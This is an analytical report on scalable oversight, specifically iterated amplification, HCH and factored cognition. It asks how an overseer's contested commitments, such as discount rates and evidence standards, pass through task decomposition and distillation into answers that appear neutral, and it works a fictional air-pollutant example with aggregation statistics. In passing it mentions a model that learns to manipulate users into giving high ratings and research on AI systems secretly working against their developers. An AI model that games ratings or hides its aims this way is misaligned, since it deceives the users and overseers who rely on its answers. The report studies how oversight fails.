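# Whether amplification and task decomposition hide an overseer's ideological commitments behind apparently neutral answers

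## What amplification is and what hiding a commitment in it would mean

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for one person to answer or even check. A human overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model being trained, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to give that answer directly, and the cycle repeats with a somewhat better model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei of OpenAI (2018), is the standard account. The method belongs to scalable oversight, a family of techniques that use AI to help people judge work they otherwise couldn't.

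The overseer is a person with views on questions that informed, competent people disagree about and the available evidence doesn't settle, such as how much a government should redistribute or how much a benefit should count if it arrives in fifty years. This report calls such views contested commitments. The worry is that the overseer's contested commitments persist as tasks are split and their results recombined, and end up in answers that appear purely technical.

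### Why scale up an overseer at all

A model in training needs some signal of how well it is doing. In Go, the signal comes from the rules, and in photograph labelling it can come from a person. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train models on tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, where nobody can understand enough of the problem to judge a proposed answer. Waiting for results works in principle, but a city needs about ten years to learn whether its new transit system was a good idea. The usual shortcut is to train on a measurable quantity that tends to track what people want. This fails when the model optimizes that quantity too hard. For example, a model rewarded for user-reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

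The problem now extends to AI safety research itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the plan to have AI agents do the research that is supposed to show the next generation of agents to be safe. Much of that research has no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when they judge it. Training on human approval then leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper identifies two possible remedies: training on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over, or using scalable oversight to break the hard judgement into easier ones.

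### One turn of the cycle

Write H for the overseer and X for the model in training. In the 2018 version four processes run side by side:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help with it. X answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges H writes an answer to the original question, and the developers store the transcript.
2. A separate model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what H does, both in choosing subquestions and in writing the final answer.
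3. H′ takes H's place and works through fresh questions with X, which yields a large stock of questions with answers.
4. X trains on that stock. It gets each question and its final answer, without the subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then break slightly harder questions into simple pieces for X to answer, and X learns from the slightly better answers that result. H gradually becomes a coordinator. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M, and describes the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

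That imitation step is called distillation, and in it the model learns to give the answer without the intermediate steps. According to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, performance rises with each amplification and drops a little with each distillation, and the two together must produce a net gain. Distillation also has to preserve alignment, so that if the combined system of human and model is honest, the model that imitates it is honest too.

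From the transcripts, H′ learns how one person asks questions and weighs the answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no external measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the human combines the subanswers, which "usually involves both facts and value judgments". In their example, the overseer compares two designs for a public transit system by asking which is more useful, which costs less in total, and what risks each carries. The question of total cost breaks down into construction, maintenance, and how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. That last part covers interest rates on debt and an instruction to evaluate "our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much less a benefit counts merely for coming later. Three levels down in a costing exercise, somebody therefore has to put a number on a question that philosophers and economists have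 disputed for a century.

Christiano and colleagues want X to absorb such judgements. They hope it will learn the overseer's values as well as skills, and by their standards it would fail if it learned only the skills. Passing on values is therefore not a defect in itself, but it becomes one when the values are contested and the reader can't see them.

### Factored cognition and HCH

All of this assumes that people can break hard thinking into pieces. Ought, a research organisation, gave the name factored cognition to the idea that many small, mostly independent contributions from people who don't know the big picture can add up to a solution none of them could have reached alone. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes, a computer, and the option to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself who work so fast that their answers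 arrive at once. Each of those copies then gets 100 assistants too, and so on.

It is unclear how widely this works, since not every task divides cleanly and the pieces may lose important context, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes in reviewing the field. Still, the basic pattern is already in use. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that has an AI forecaster write one to five subquestions for colleagues who never learn the top-level question, then combine their forecasts. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had a model write code that splits a long input and calls a model on the parts. On a task that requires comparing pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 58 with one level of such calls. The top-level model, rather than a person, chooses the subquestions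 in these systems, so for present purposes it is the overseer.

The ideal that the training cycle approximates is older than the 2018 paper. Paul Christiano described it in January 2016, in a post now on the forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*. Suppose a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on until a copy gets a question easy enough to answer alone. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the whole tree. If the questions never become easy enough, the definition doesn't determine a unique answer, as Christiano conceded to a commenter. The same commenter asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. Christiano guessed something like getting from no calculus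 to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of one person's thought.

Christiano thought HCH was the best precise specification then available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he saw plenty of problems with it. He hoped that practical approximations would stay aligned with that judgement, adding in brackets, "At least when the human is suitably prudent and wise". He also acknowledged that a more guarded human makes the system less capable.

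In the comments, Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters: which human sits in the tree and how long each copy gets to think. Adding levels or time doesn't change the first parameter, so every node in Hugh's tree is still Hugh. There is also no outside standard to correct him, because the aim is an agent that does what the overseer would want, and in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* "would want" means whatever repeated amplification of that overseer produces.

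Even if Hugh and Hannah are both very wise, it may matter whose tree it is, because they might agree on only some questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which supports this whole programme, assumes that even people with all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think would still disagree about which actions are good, across individuals and cultures. The philosophical essay *On the limits of idealized values* goes further and questions whether an idealised version of a person supplies an authoritative standard of value even for that person, at least without strong empirical assumptions. If either is right, requiring overseers to be prudent and wise narrows the field but still leaves a choice among people with different commitments.

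A tree of copies also lacks something that an ordinary committee has. Christiano and colleagues list it as an advantage over human organisations that nobody needs to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences" among the copies. For getting work done, that is surely an advantage. It also means that no colleague in the next office objects to the time preference. (Whether a lean that every copy shares shrinks or grows on its way up the tree is a separate, mathematical question.)

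### What distillation throws away

Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the trained model's procedure will generally not mirror it. They regard this as a strength because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole, which the trained model can do.

A complete tree never exists, even during training. Each round performs only one level of splitting, and the overseer gets everything below that level as answers X learned to give in earlier rounds. The developers have transcripts of the overseer's own exchanges, but each transcript is one level deep. Suppose the overseer settled on a time preference early on, while answering a minor question about maintenance budgets. When the transit question comes up many rounds later, X may return a cost comparison with that preference built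 in. The transcript would contain a cost figure and nothing about the future.

This is in tension with one of the main attractions of decomposition. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* recommends splitting tasks up because it makes a language model's reasoning explicit, so people can supervise it more easily. Amplification gives some of that benefit to the people doing the training but none to the eventual user. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, once a system is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That person can ask for reasons, but X trained on questions and final answers, so its explanation is another answer, and nothing guarantees that it matches the steps that produced the first.

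A developer could skip the final distillation and serve users the amplified system itself, with its intermediate steps visible. This takes more computation. In the 2018 experiments, one level of amplification took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′ for each question. Showing the steps also might not be enough. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* raises the possibility that every worker in a tree acts sensibly on what they can see and no step looks like a mistake, but the tree as a whole still goes wrong because nobody sees all of it.

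### Three tests for laundering

"Laundering" seems a fair word for making one person's opinion look like analysis. As a working definition, an amplified answer launders a contested commitment if it meets three tests.

The first is dependence. If an equally competent overseer with different commitments replaces the original and the process runs again from the start, the answer must change by more than it would between two runs with the same overseer. Competence has to be equal because the test would otherwise pick up ordinary mistakes. Matching it is difficult in practice because people on opposite sides of a political question tend to doubt each other's competence, so it has to be measured using questions with known answers. Published schemes largely leave out disagreement between competent overseers. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current protocols assume that a single human can judge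 each subtask clearly and correctly, but on hard questions experts will still disagree about some subtasks.

The next requirement is concealment, which means that neither the answer nor its stated reasons reveal the dependence to a reader. For example, "Design B costs less over its lifetime" conceals a time preference that would be visible if the answer added "provided that savings in thirty years count nearly as much as savings today." A specialist might be able to reconstruct the missing premise, but the test is what most readers, who aren't specialists, can learn from the answer.

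*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an aligned system as one that recognises when a question depends on a disagreement between people, and then either picks an action that is reasonable whoever is right or hands the question back for more human deliberation. A model that did this reliably would not pass off its overseer's commitments as neutral answers. Amplification could teach this habit if the overseer had it. But overseers can only flag the commitments they notice, and they tend to mistake a commitment for a fact when everyone around them shares it.

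The last test is undue authority. Readers must trust the answer more than they would if the overseer stated the same conclusion as an opinion. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the mechanism for AI advice in general: people who mistake a model's value-laden advice for neutral information may unknowingly bring its values into their own decisions. Some of the extra trust is deserved. If a tree has checked every construction estimate against comparable projects, its cost estimates are more reliable than Hugh's own. But this checking gives it no better basis than Hugh has for deciding how much the future should count, so the trust becomes undue when readers extend it from the costs to the time preference.

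These tests distinguish laundering from factual error and deception, neither of which it requires. Evidence could in principle correct a factual error, but every figure in the transit comparison might be accurate and the answer could still launder a commitment. The overseer may also be entirely sincere and the model may be hiding nothing, so detecting lies does not protect against laundering. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* likewise distinguishes misleading answers from intentional deception, on the ground that a system trained on human judgements may have no notion of truth apart from which answers people rate best.

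Openly declared values also fall outside the definition, because they aren't concealed. A think tank with a well-known political position may produce one-sided reports, but readers know whose reports they are. Some AI systems are designed to be similarly open about their values. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) presents a system called CHAL in which agents argue under explicit value systems, and the user can set the weight of any value to zero. The paper acknowledges that a weight of zero doesn't remove the value from the outputs, since the underlying language models bring implicit values from their training, so a system that declares some values can still have others that nobody thought to declare.

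### How direct the evidence is

Nobody has published the obvious experiment, which would take two equally competent overseers with opposed commitments, run the full cycle for each on a politically contested question, and show the two models' answers to readers who don't know where they came from. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of points, and used a hard-coded algorithm instead of a person to split up the problems. Their method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a shortest path has one right length, whoever is asking, and the experimenters state that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Ought ran factored evaluation with human participants, but on claims about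 movie reviews.

Most of the published evidence on contested questions therefore comes from settings that share only part of the structure: teams of human researchers who analyse the same data, AI agents with assigned beliefs, and chatbots in public use. The first two provide evidence mainly about dependence, and the chatbots mainly about what readers take to be neutral.

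## A worked example: one policy question, two overseers

Suppose a government asks an amplified model whether to tighten the limit on an air pollutant. (This example and all its figures are fictional.) Meeting the tighter limit would cost $100 million now and prevent 40 deaths 30 years from now. Hugh and Hannah, two equally competent overseers, both value a prevented death at $10 million, so both value the benefit at $400 million when it arrives.

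The cost falls today, so they have to convert the benefit into today's money. The standard method is discounting, which shrinks a future benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. Hannah uses 3%, so over 30 years she divides the $400 million by about 2.43 and gets about $165 million, and the rule passes. Hugh uses 7%, so he divides by about 7.61 and gets about $53 million, and the rule fails.

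### The two trees

Here is Hannah's tree, in more detail than it would have in any real training run. The notes in italics mark where a contested commitment can enter.

- Should the government tighten the limit? Yes, because $165 million is more than $100 million. *(which subquestions to ask; how to combine the answers)*
  - What does the tighter limit cost? $100 million, now.
    - Which costs count? Whatever the plants spend on new equipment. *(how to define terms)*
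  - How many deaths does it prevent? 40, in 30 years.
    - Whose deaths count? Those of people living in this country. *(how to define terms)*
    - Which studies are reliable enough to use? All of them, including one that specialists dispute. *(how much evidence is enough)*
  - Are there other effects to include? None with a dependable dollar value. *(what to leave out)*
  - What is the benefit worth today? $165 million.
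    - What is a prevented death worth? $10 million. *(default numbers)*
    - What is the discount rate? 3%. *(default numbers)*

Hugh asks the same subquestions and answers all but one of the leaves in the same way:

- Should the government tighten the limit? No, because $53 million is less than $100 million.
  - What does the tighter limit cost? $100 million, now.
    - Which costs count? Whatever the plants spend on new equipment.
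  - How many deaths does it prevent? 40, in 30 years.
    - Whose deaths count? Those of people living in this country.
    - Which studies are reliable enough to use? All of them, including the disputed one.
  - Are there other effects to include? None with a dependable dollar value.
  - What is the benefit worth today? $53 million.
    - What is a prevented death worth? $10 million.
    - What is the discount rate? 7%.

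Now suppose somebody persuades Hugh to use 3%. This time, however, he takes a stricter view of the evidence and discards the disputed study, which accounts for half of the deaths. Two branches of his tree change:

- How many deaths does it prevent? 20, in 30 years.
  - Which studies are reliable enough to use? All except the disputed one.
- What is the benefit worth today? $82 million.
  - What is a prevented death worth? $10 million.
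  - What is the discount rate? 3%.

The rule fails again. Hugh has conceded the whole argument about discounting and his recommendation is the same as before.

After distillation, when the model gives its final answer without the tree, a reader would see one of these:

> Yes. The tighter limit would cost about $100 million and bring health benefits with a present value of about $165 million.

> No. The tighter limit would cost about $100 million and bring health benefits with a present value of about $53 million.

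> No. The tighter limit would cost about $100 million and bring health benefits with a present value of about $82 million.

The phrase "present value" is the only clue that somebody chose a discount rate. A reader who knows the term could ask which rate was used, but nothing in the third answer would prompt anyone to ask about a study they have never heard of.

This result depends on the figures chosen. If the rule cost $20 million, all three answers would be yes, and the overseers' commitments would affect only how worthwhile it looked. An invented example can show how a commitment gets from a leaf to the root, but not how often that happens.

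### The discount rate

Hugh could reply that his 7% is a technical input that has nothing to do with his values. Plants can't invest the money they spend on filters elsewhere, and market returns show roughly what society gives up. The US government has traditionally taken a similar approach. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, has used private market interest rates as a rough benchmark, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

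But observing market rates can't establish that they are the right guide to how much future lives should count. Broughel (2023), in a comment to OMB published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, called the discount rate "an ethical choice, not an objective one". OMB had proposed a rate based on the return on long-term government debt, and Broughel thought drawing a number out of a hat would be just as scientifically defensible. The source is notable because the complaint that discounting hides ethical judgments is at least as common among people who want more regulation.

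The Ramsey approach, an alternative to market rates, builds the rate from its parts using the formula r = δ + ηg. Here δ is pure time preference, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and g is the long-run growth rate. Cordes reports that the UK government sets these at 1.5%, 1.0 and 2.0%, which gives 3.5%. An overseer could turn each into its own subquestion, and the result would look more rigorous than a bare 3.5%. Only g is a forecast, though, so splitting up the question has moved the commitment into the subquestions about δ and η. With δ at zero, as many philosophers would prefer, the rate falls to 2%, and the pollutant rule passes even on Hugh's figure of 20 deaths.

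Here is what some official rates would do to the example, where the rule needs $100 million to pass:

| Discount rate | Official use | Benefit with 40 deaths | Benefit with 20 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US default in the 2023 revision | $221 million | $110 million |
| 3% | Lower US rate in the 2003 circular | $165 million | $82 million |
| 3.5% | UK government | $143 million | $71 million |
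| 7% | Higher US rate in the 2003 circular | $53 million | $26 million |
| 10% | Original US default | $23 million | $11 million |

The United States has changed its recommended discount rate several times. OMB's first guidance recommended 10%, and in 1992 it lowered that to 7%. In its 2003 circular, OMB told agencies to use 3% as well as 7%. The Biden administration's November 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains, and set a single default of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft. The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB rescinded it in February 2025, after an executive order directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, 2025). Cordes, writing in February 2026, treats the 2003 circular as the current guidance, so the official rates are again 3% and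 7%. An agency that used both for the pollutant rule would find that the rule passes at one rate and fails at the other.

Some of these changes had technical reasons. Cordes, a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, agreed that there was a case for a rate below 7%, but objected that 1.7% was falsely precise and reflected years in which monetary policy had deliberately held interest rates down. He suggested about 3%, with a low of 2% and a high of 4% or 5%. At 5% the benefit of the pollutant rule is $93 million, so rates that one expert considers reasonable lead to both verdicts. The 2025 reversal is harder to explain as a technical correction, because it came in an order about deregulation, and wanting fewer regulations is not evidence about how much a life saved in 2056 should count today.

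A default can also change inside a tool. COBRA is software from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, describes how the EPA updated the tool's discount rate to follow the order. If a leaf in Hannah's tree called software like this, it would return a figure already calculated with somebody else's rate, and no copy of Hannah would have asked about discounting.

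### How much evidence is enough

Hugh's decision to discard the study looks like ordinary quality control, and it may be. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether such decisions can be free of values. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) makes the classic case that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The usual statistical thresholds still require this judgment, since choosing a 5% significance level means choosing how often to risk being wrong.

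This is the argument from inductive risk, which is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In the pollutant example, relying on a bad study could make the plants spend $100 million for half the expected benefit, and discarding a good one could defeat the rule and leave all 40 deaths unprevented. Someone who minds the wasted money more will demand stronger evidence of harm. Hugh could do this without realising it. Rudner was analysing the logic of accepting hypotheses, and left the study of what scientists actually do to psychology and sociology.

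Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that accepting hypotheses would require value judgements and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. Suppose someone asks a scientist whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more certainty than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give them the probability and let each decide. This defends the value-free ideal, the view that social and ethical values should stay out of the core of scientific reasoning and that the people who use the results should supply their own.

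Jeffrey's advice would change Hugh's answer. Suppose the disputed study has a 30% chance of being right. Discarding it gives an estimate of 20 deaths prevented, but weighting it by its probability gives 20 + 0.3 × 20 = 26, worth about $107 million at 3%, and the rule passes. Any probability above about 21% is enough. A study that is probably wrong can therefore justify the rule, so a leaf that returns only "unreliable" omits the probability needed to answer the root question.

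So why not have every node pass up probabilities? Jeffrey himself admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly given evidence supports a hypothesis. Rudner had also anticipated the move. To report that the probability is 30% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 30%, and the question of how sure to be comes back. (Jeffrey's answer was that scientists shouldn't accept that kind of hypothesis either.)

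Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raises what seems a more practical objection. Scientists make risky choices long before they have a hypothesis to assign a probability to, and the people who use the results never see those choices. Her example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats for two years. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rat livers for the original study, for the EPA in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and got a different tumour count each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted, and a published account described four votes out of seven as "consensus". Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the new count.

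Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally protect against bias, but it couldn't fully do so here because the two higher doses caused liver damage visible under the microscope, and most of the borderline cases were at those doses. None of this proves that anybody's values affected the counts, and the standard categories for liver abnormalities had also changed by 1990. But it does show how much a tumour count can depend on judgement. A regulator who asked for a probability, as Jeffrey recommends, would have received one calculated from whichever count the analyst used.

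Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences of error when they classify borderline cases, although they mustn't see a tumour because they want one to be there. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* she goes further and calls value-free science "unacceptable science" in areas that inform public policy. On her view, Hugh may be right to let the stakes affect his standard of evidence. His fault, if he has one, is returning "20 deaths" without mentioning that they did.

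The argument continues. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's reasoning but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must report results. John Norton replies in *Epistemic Virtues* that Rudner's paper "establishes no such thing". Norton also treats scientific virtues as convenient stand-ins for background facts. If he is right about this in Hugh's case, Hugh's strictness may reflect a belief about how often such studies turn out wrong, which further evidence could correct.

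We can assess amplification without settling the philosophical dispute. Even if Jeffrey is right about what scientists ought to do, that isn't what happens in a tree whose leaves accept or reject studies. Hugh's leaf question was which studies were "reliable enough", and he had to choose a threshold to answer it.

### Questions, definitions, omissions and sums

The other entry points get less attention from philosophers, perhaps because they look like routine details. Hannah and Hugh both took the root question to be whether benefits exceed costs, but the US Congress didn't. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set air pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health benefits. An overseer who thought as Congress did would ask what level of the pollutant endangers health and what the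 available technology can achieve, and might never ask for a discount rate. Although Hannah and Hugh disagree about the answer, comparing their trees would never reveal the view they share about what the question is.

Definitions can also determine much of the result. "Whose deaths count?" got the answer "people living in this country", which is close to the 2003 circular's instruction to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 revision made it easier to include global effects. If the pollutant drifts across a border, the choice of population could double the number of deaths counted or leave it unchanged, but the distilled answer would refer only to "health benefits" in both cases.

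The EPA's January 2026 rule on gas turbine emissions is part of a live dispute about what to leave out. In it, the agency announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing air pollution while it looked for better methods, saying that the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than they deserved. The agency has a point, since Hannah's $165 million is more precise than anything she knows. But if you apply the policy to the pollutant example, the calculation has $100 million on one side and nothing on the other. An agency spokeswoman insisted that not monetizing the effects "does not equal not considering" them. Mondaq's *There's No Such Thing As "Cost" Analysis Or "Benefit" Analysis* replies that any decision to regulate or not implies a judgement about whether the benefits are worth it, so it is better to make that judgement explicit. A decision made without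 the uncertain number still places a value on the benefits, and where costs are easier to price than lives, the omission favours rejecting the rule.

Somebody then has to combine the answers. Cordes points out that subtracting total costs from total benefits, though it seems neutral, implicitly gives a dollar the same weight whoever gains or loses it. An egalitarian would object if the people breathing the pollutant are poor and the plants' owners are rich. The 2023 revision invited agencies to give more weight to effects on people with low incomes. Cordes opposed making this the main approach, because the case for particular weights rests largely on subjective views and because a single weighted total mixes efficiency with fairness. He preferred to report the total and the distribution separately and leave the weighing to politicians. That would be a good way to avoid laundering, but it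 has to be done deliberately at the root of an amplification tree, because the natural answer to "should we adopt the rule?" is yes or no.

### Would a careful overseer flag the discount rate?

Hannah could probably avoid hiding her time preference. The dispute about discount rates is well known, and US agencies already have instructions to use both 3% and 7%. If Hannah did the same, she would answer that the rule passes at 3% and fails at 7%. A model trained on answers like that could keep the caveat after distillation, because the caveat is part of the final answer.

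Hugh does the same after discarding the disputed study. His benefit is $82 million at 3% and $26 million at 7%, so he sincerely reports that the rule fails at both rates. This flag is accurate, but it makes the answer more misleading, because the reader concludes that the answer doesn't depend on the controversial assumption and trusts it more.

Flagging works well for the discount rate because it is a named number with well-known alternatives. The $10 million value of a prevented death could be flagged too. A standard of evidence is much easier to miss, since "the study is unreliable" looks like a finding about the study. Definitions go unflagged when everyone in the overseer's profession uses the same ones, and so does the rule for combining answers, because addition doesn't feel like a choice. The default inside a borrowed tool goes unflagged if nobody inspects the tool. A subquestion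 nobody asked or an effect nobody thought to include can't be flagged because it isn't in the tree.

An overseer who notices a doubtful choice may still be unable to tell whether it matters. Discarding the study changes the verdict only if the discount rate is between about 2.3% and 4.7%. Below that range the rule passes even with 20 deaths, and above it the rule fails even with 40. The copy of Hugh who judges the study sees neither the discount rate nor the cost. He could report every doubtful choice to the copy above him, but a tree with thousands of leaves would produce thousands of caveats, and some other copy of Hugh would have to decide which of them the reader needs. If he doesn't report this one, the copy at the root receives the number 20 with no sign that it could have been 40.

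## Whether a shared bias shrinks or grows as it passes up the tree

In the pollutant example, a change at one leaf reversed the verdict. A real tree might have thousands of leaves, with Hugh or a model of Hugh at every one. Larger groups usually give better answers because individual mistakes cancel out, but copies of Hugh share his opinions, so those don't cancel out in the same way. Depending on how the tree combines the copies' answers, a shared bias can stay the same size, shrink, or grow until a slight preference looks like near-certainty.

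### What averaging removes

Suppose n copies of Hugh estimate the same quantity, such as the number of deaths a tighter limit would prevent. Each copy's answer is off by b + e. Here b is the lean that every copy shares, and e is that copy's own random slip, which averages zero, has variance σ², and is independent of the other copies' slips. The mean of the n answers is then off by b plus the mean of the slips. When we square this and take the expected value, the cross term vanishes because the slips average zero, and the variance of the mean slip is σ²/n. That leaves:

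expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Averaging more copies drives the error from independent slips towards zero but doesn't reduce the error from the shared lean. If the slips have a standard deviation of 10 deaths and the shared lean is 2 deaths, one copy's expected squared error is 4 + 100 = 104. Averaging 20 copies reduces it to 4 + 5 = 9, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 4.1. The shared lean accounts for 4% of the error with one copy and 98% with 1,000. With that many copies, the average also barely changes from one run to the next, which readers would normally take as a sign of reliability.

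How large b is depends on who or what is answering. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured it for AI models using Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models. A team of 30 copies of the same model typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. The copies answered separately, and their remaining errors were uncorrelated once the researchers allowed for the error that all copies made on a given question, so groupthink wasn't the cause. Taking the median instead of the mean doesn't help, because adding the same amount to every answer adds it to the median too. When the copies discussed their answers for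 three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93% but the shared error didn't change.

The same two researchers report a similar pattern in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), where shared errors made up about 87% of the squared error and averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. The models were small by current standards. Because Fermi problems have right answers, the experiments measure shared mistakes of fact and can't show how strongly copies of a person would share a political lean. They do show that copies can be statistically independent and still correct very little of one another's error.

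Voting can be worse than averaging. With enough voters, the winner is almost always the answer a single copy gives most often. Suppose a copy of Hugh, asked whether a borderline study is reliable enough to use, says no 55% of the time. A majority of 1,001 copies will say no more than 99.9% of the time. If a copy of Hannah says no 45% of the time, a majority of her copies will almost always say yes. Voting makes Hugh and Hannah appear to disagree completely, although each is almost evenly split.

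### Adding up the evidence

Most questions in a tree differ from one another, so the copy at the root usually has to add up the answers rather than average them. The natural scale for this is log-odds. A probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 55% becomes about 0.2 and 98% becomes about 4. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing independent pieces of evidence equal the log-odds before plus the weight of each piece.

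Suppose the evidence is perfectly balanced on a broad question, such as whether tighter pollution limits generally do more harm than good, so an impartial reader would stay at 50%. Hugh splits the question into 20 subquestions, and every copy's answer leans by 0.2 in log-odds towards "more harm". If the copy at the root treats the answers as independent, it adds the leans to get 4, and Hugh's tree reports a probability of about 98%. If it recognises that all 20 answers share the same lean, it counts that lean once and reports only about 55%. Hannah, with an equal lean the other way, would get 2% or 45%. On any single subquestion, Hugh would be at 55% and Hannah at 45%, and a reviewer might well attribute that difference to chance.

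Random errors add up more slowly than a shared lean. If each answer has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the total for 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 4.5s, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of answers. The total lean grows in proportion to the number of answers. So whether a tree adds or averages n answers, the shared lean is √n times larger relative to the random error than it is in a single answer.

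Copies' errors could also be partly correlated, which puts the right answer somewhere between the two extremes. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then n answers are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. (This is an old result from survey statistics, and using it to discount evidence assumes roughly normal errors.) For Hugh's 20 answers it gives:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent answers | Lean at the root | Probability at the root |
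|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a big difference, so the copy at the root needs a good estimate of it. The copy will multiply the lean if its estimate is too low and discard real evidence if it is too high. Discounting for the correlation stops the lean from multiplying but doesn't remove it, so the result never returns to 50%.

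Bowkis and colleagues argue that people will often get this wrong, and that existing oversight methods don't solve the problem. In their example, ten research papers each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't secretly working against its developers. If readers treat the papers as independent, the risk looks low. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, the true risk is much higher, even if no paper contains a mistake. Some links between papers are easy to spot, such as a shared technique. Others are unknown, and a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

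Current protocols mostly assume that recombining the pieces is straightforward. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map which pieces of evidence depend on which. Another option is to rely on a handful of key papers, which leaves fewer correlations to model, but the assessment then depends on whoever picks the papers, who in an amplification tree would be Hugh.

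A shared bias can grow with depth. Suppose each copy averages the answers from below, which preserves their lean, and then adds 0.2 of its own in log-odds while writing up the result. After ten levels the lean at the root is 2, a probability of 88%. If each copy instead adds up 20 answers as though they were independent, two levels produce a lean of 80. No sensible reader would believe a probability that close to 1, which is some protection, but 88% looks reasonable.

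Distillation might contribute too, since each round trains a model on the output of an earlier one. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* applies a theory of human culture to this kind of loop, in which subtle biases grow as each generation learns from the last. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues likewise predict in *Population-level amplification of perceptual bias* that social interaction can amplify even weak biases. The 2018 amplification scheme differs from a pure chain of imitation because the overseer keeps supplying new transcripts. These should correct a model that drifts from Hugh's views, but they can't correct the views themselves.

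### When splitting a question reduces the lean

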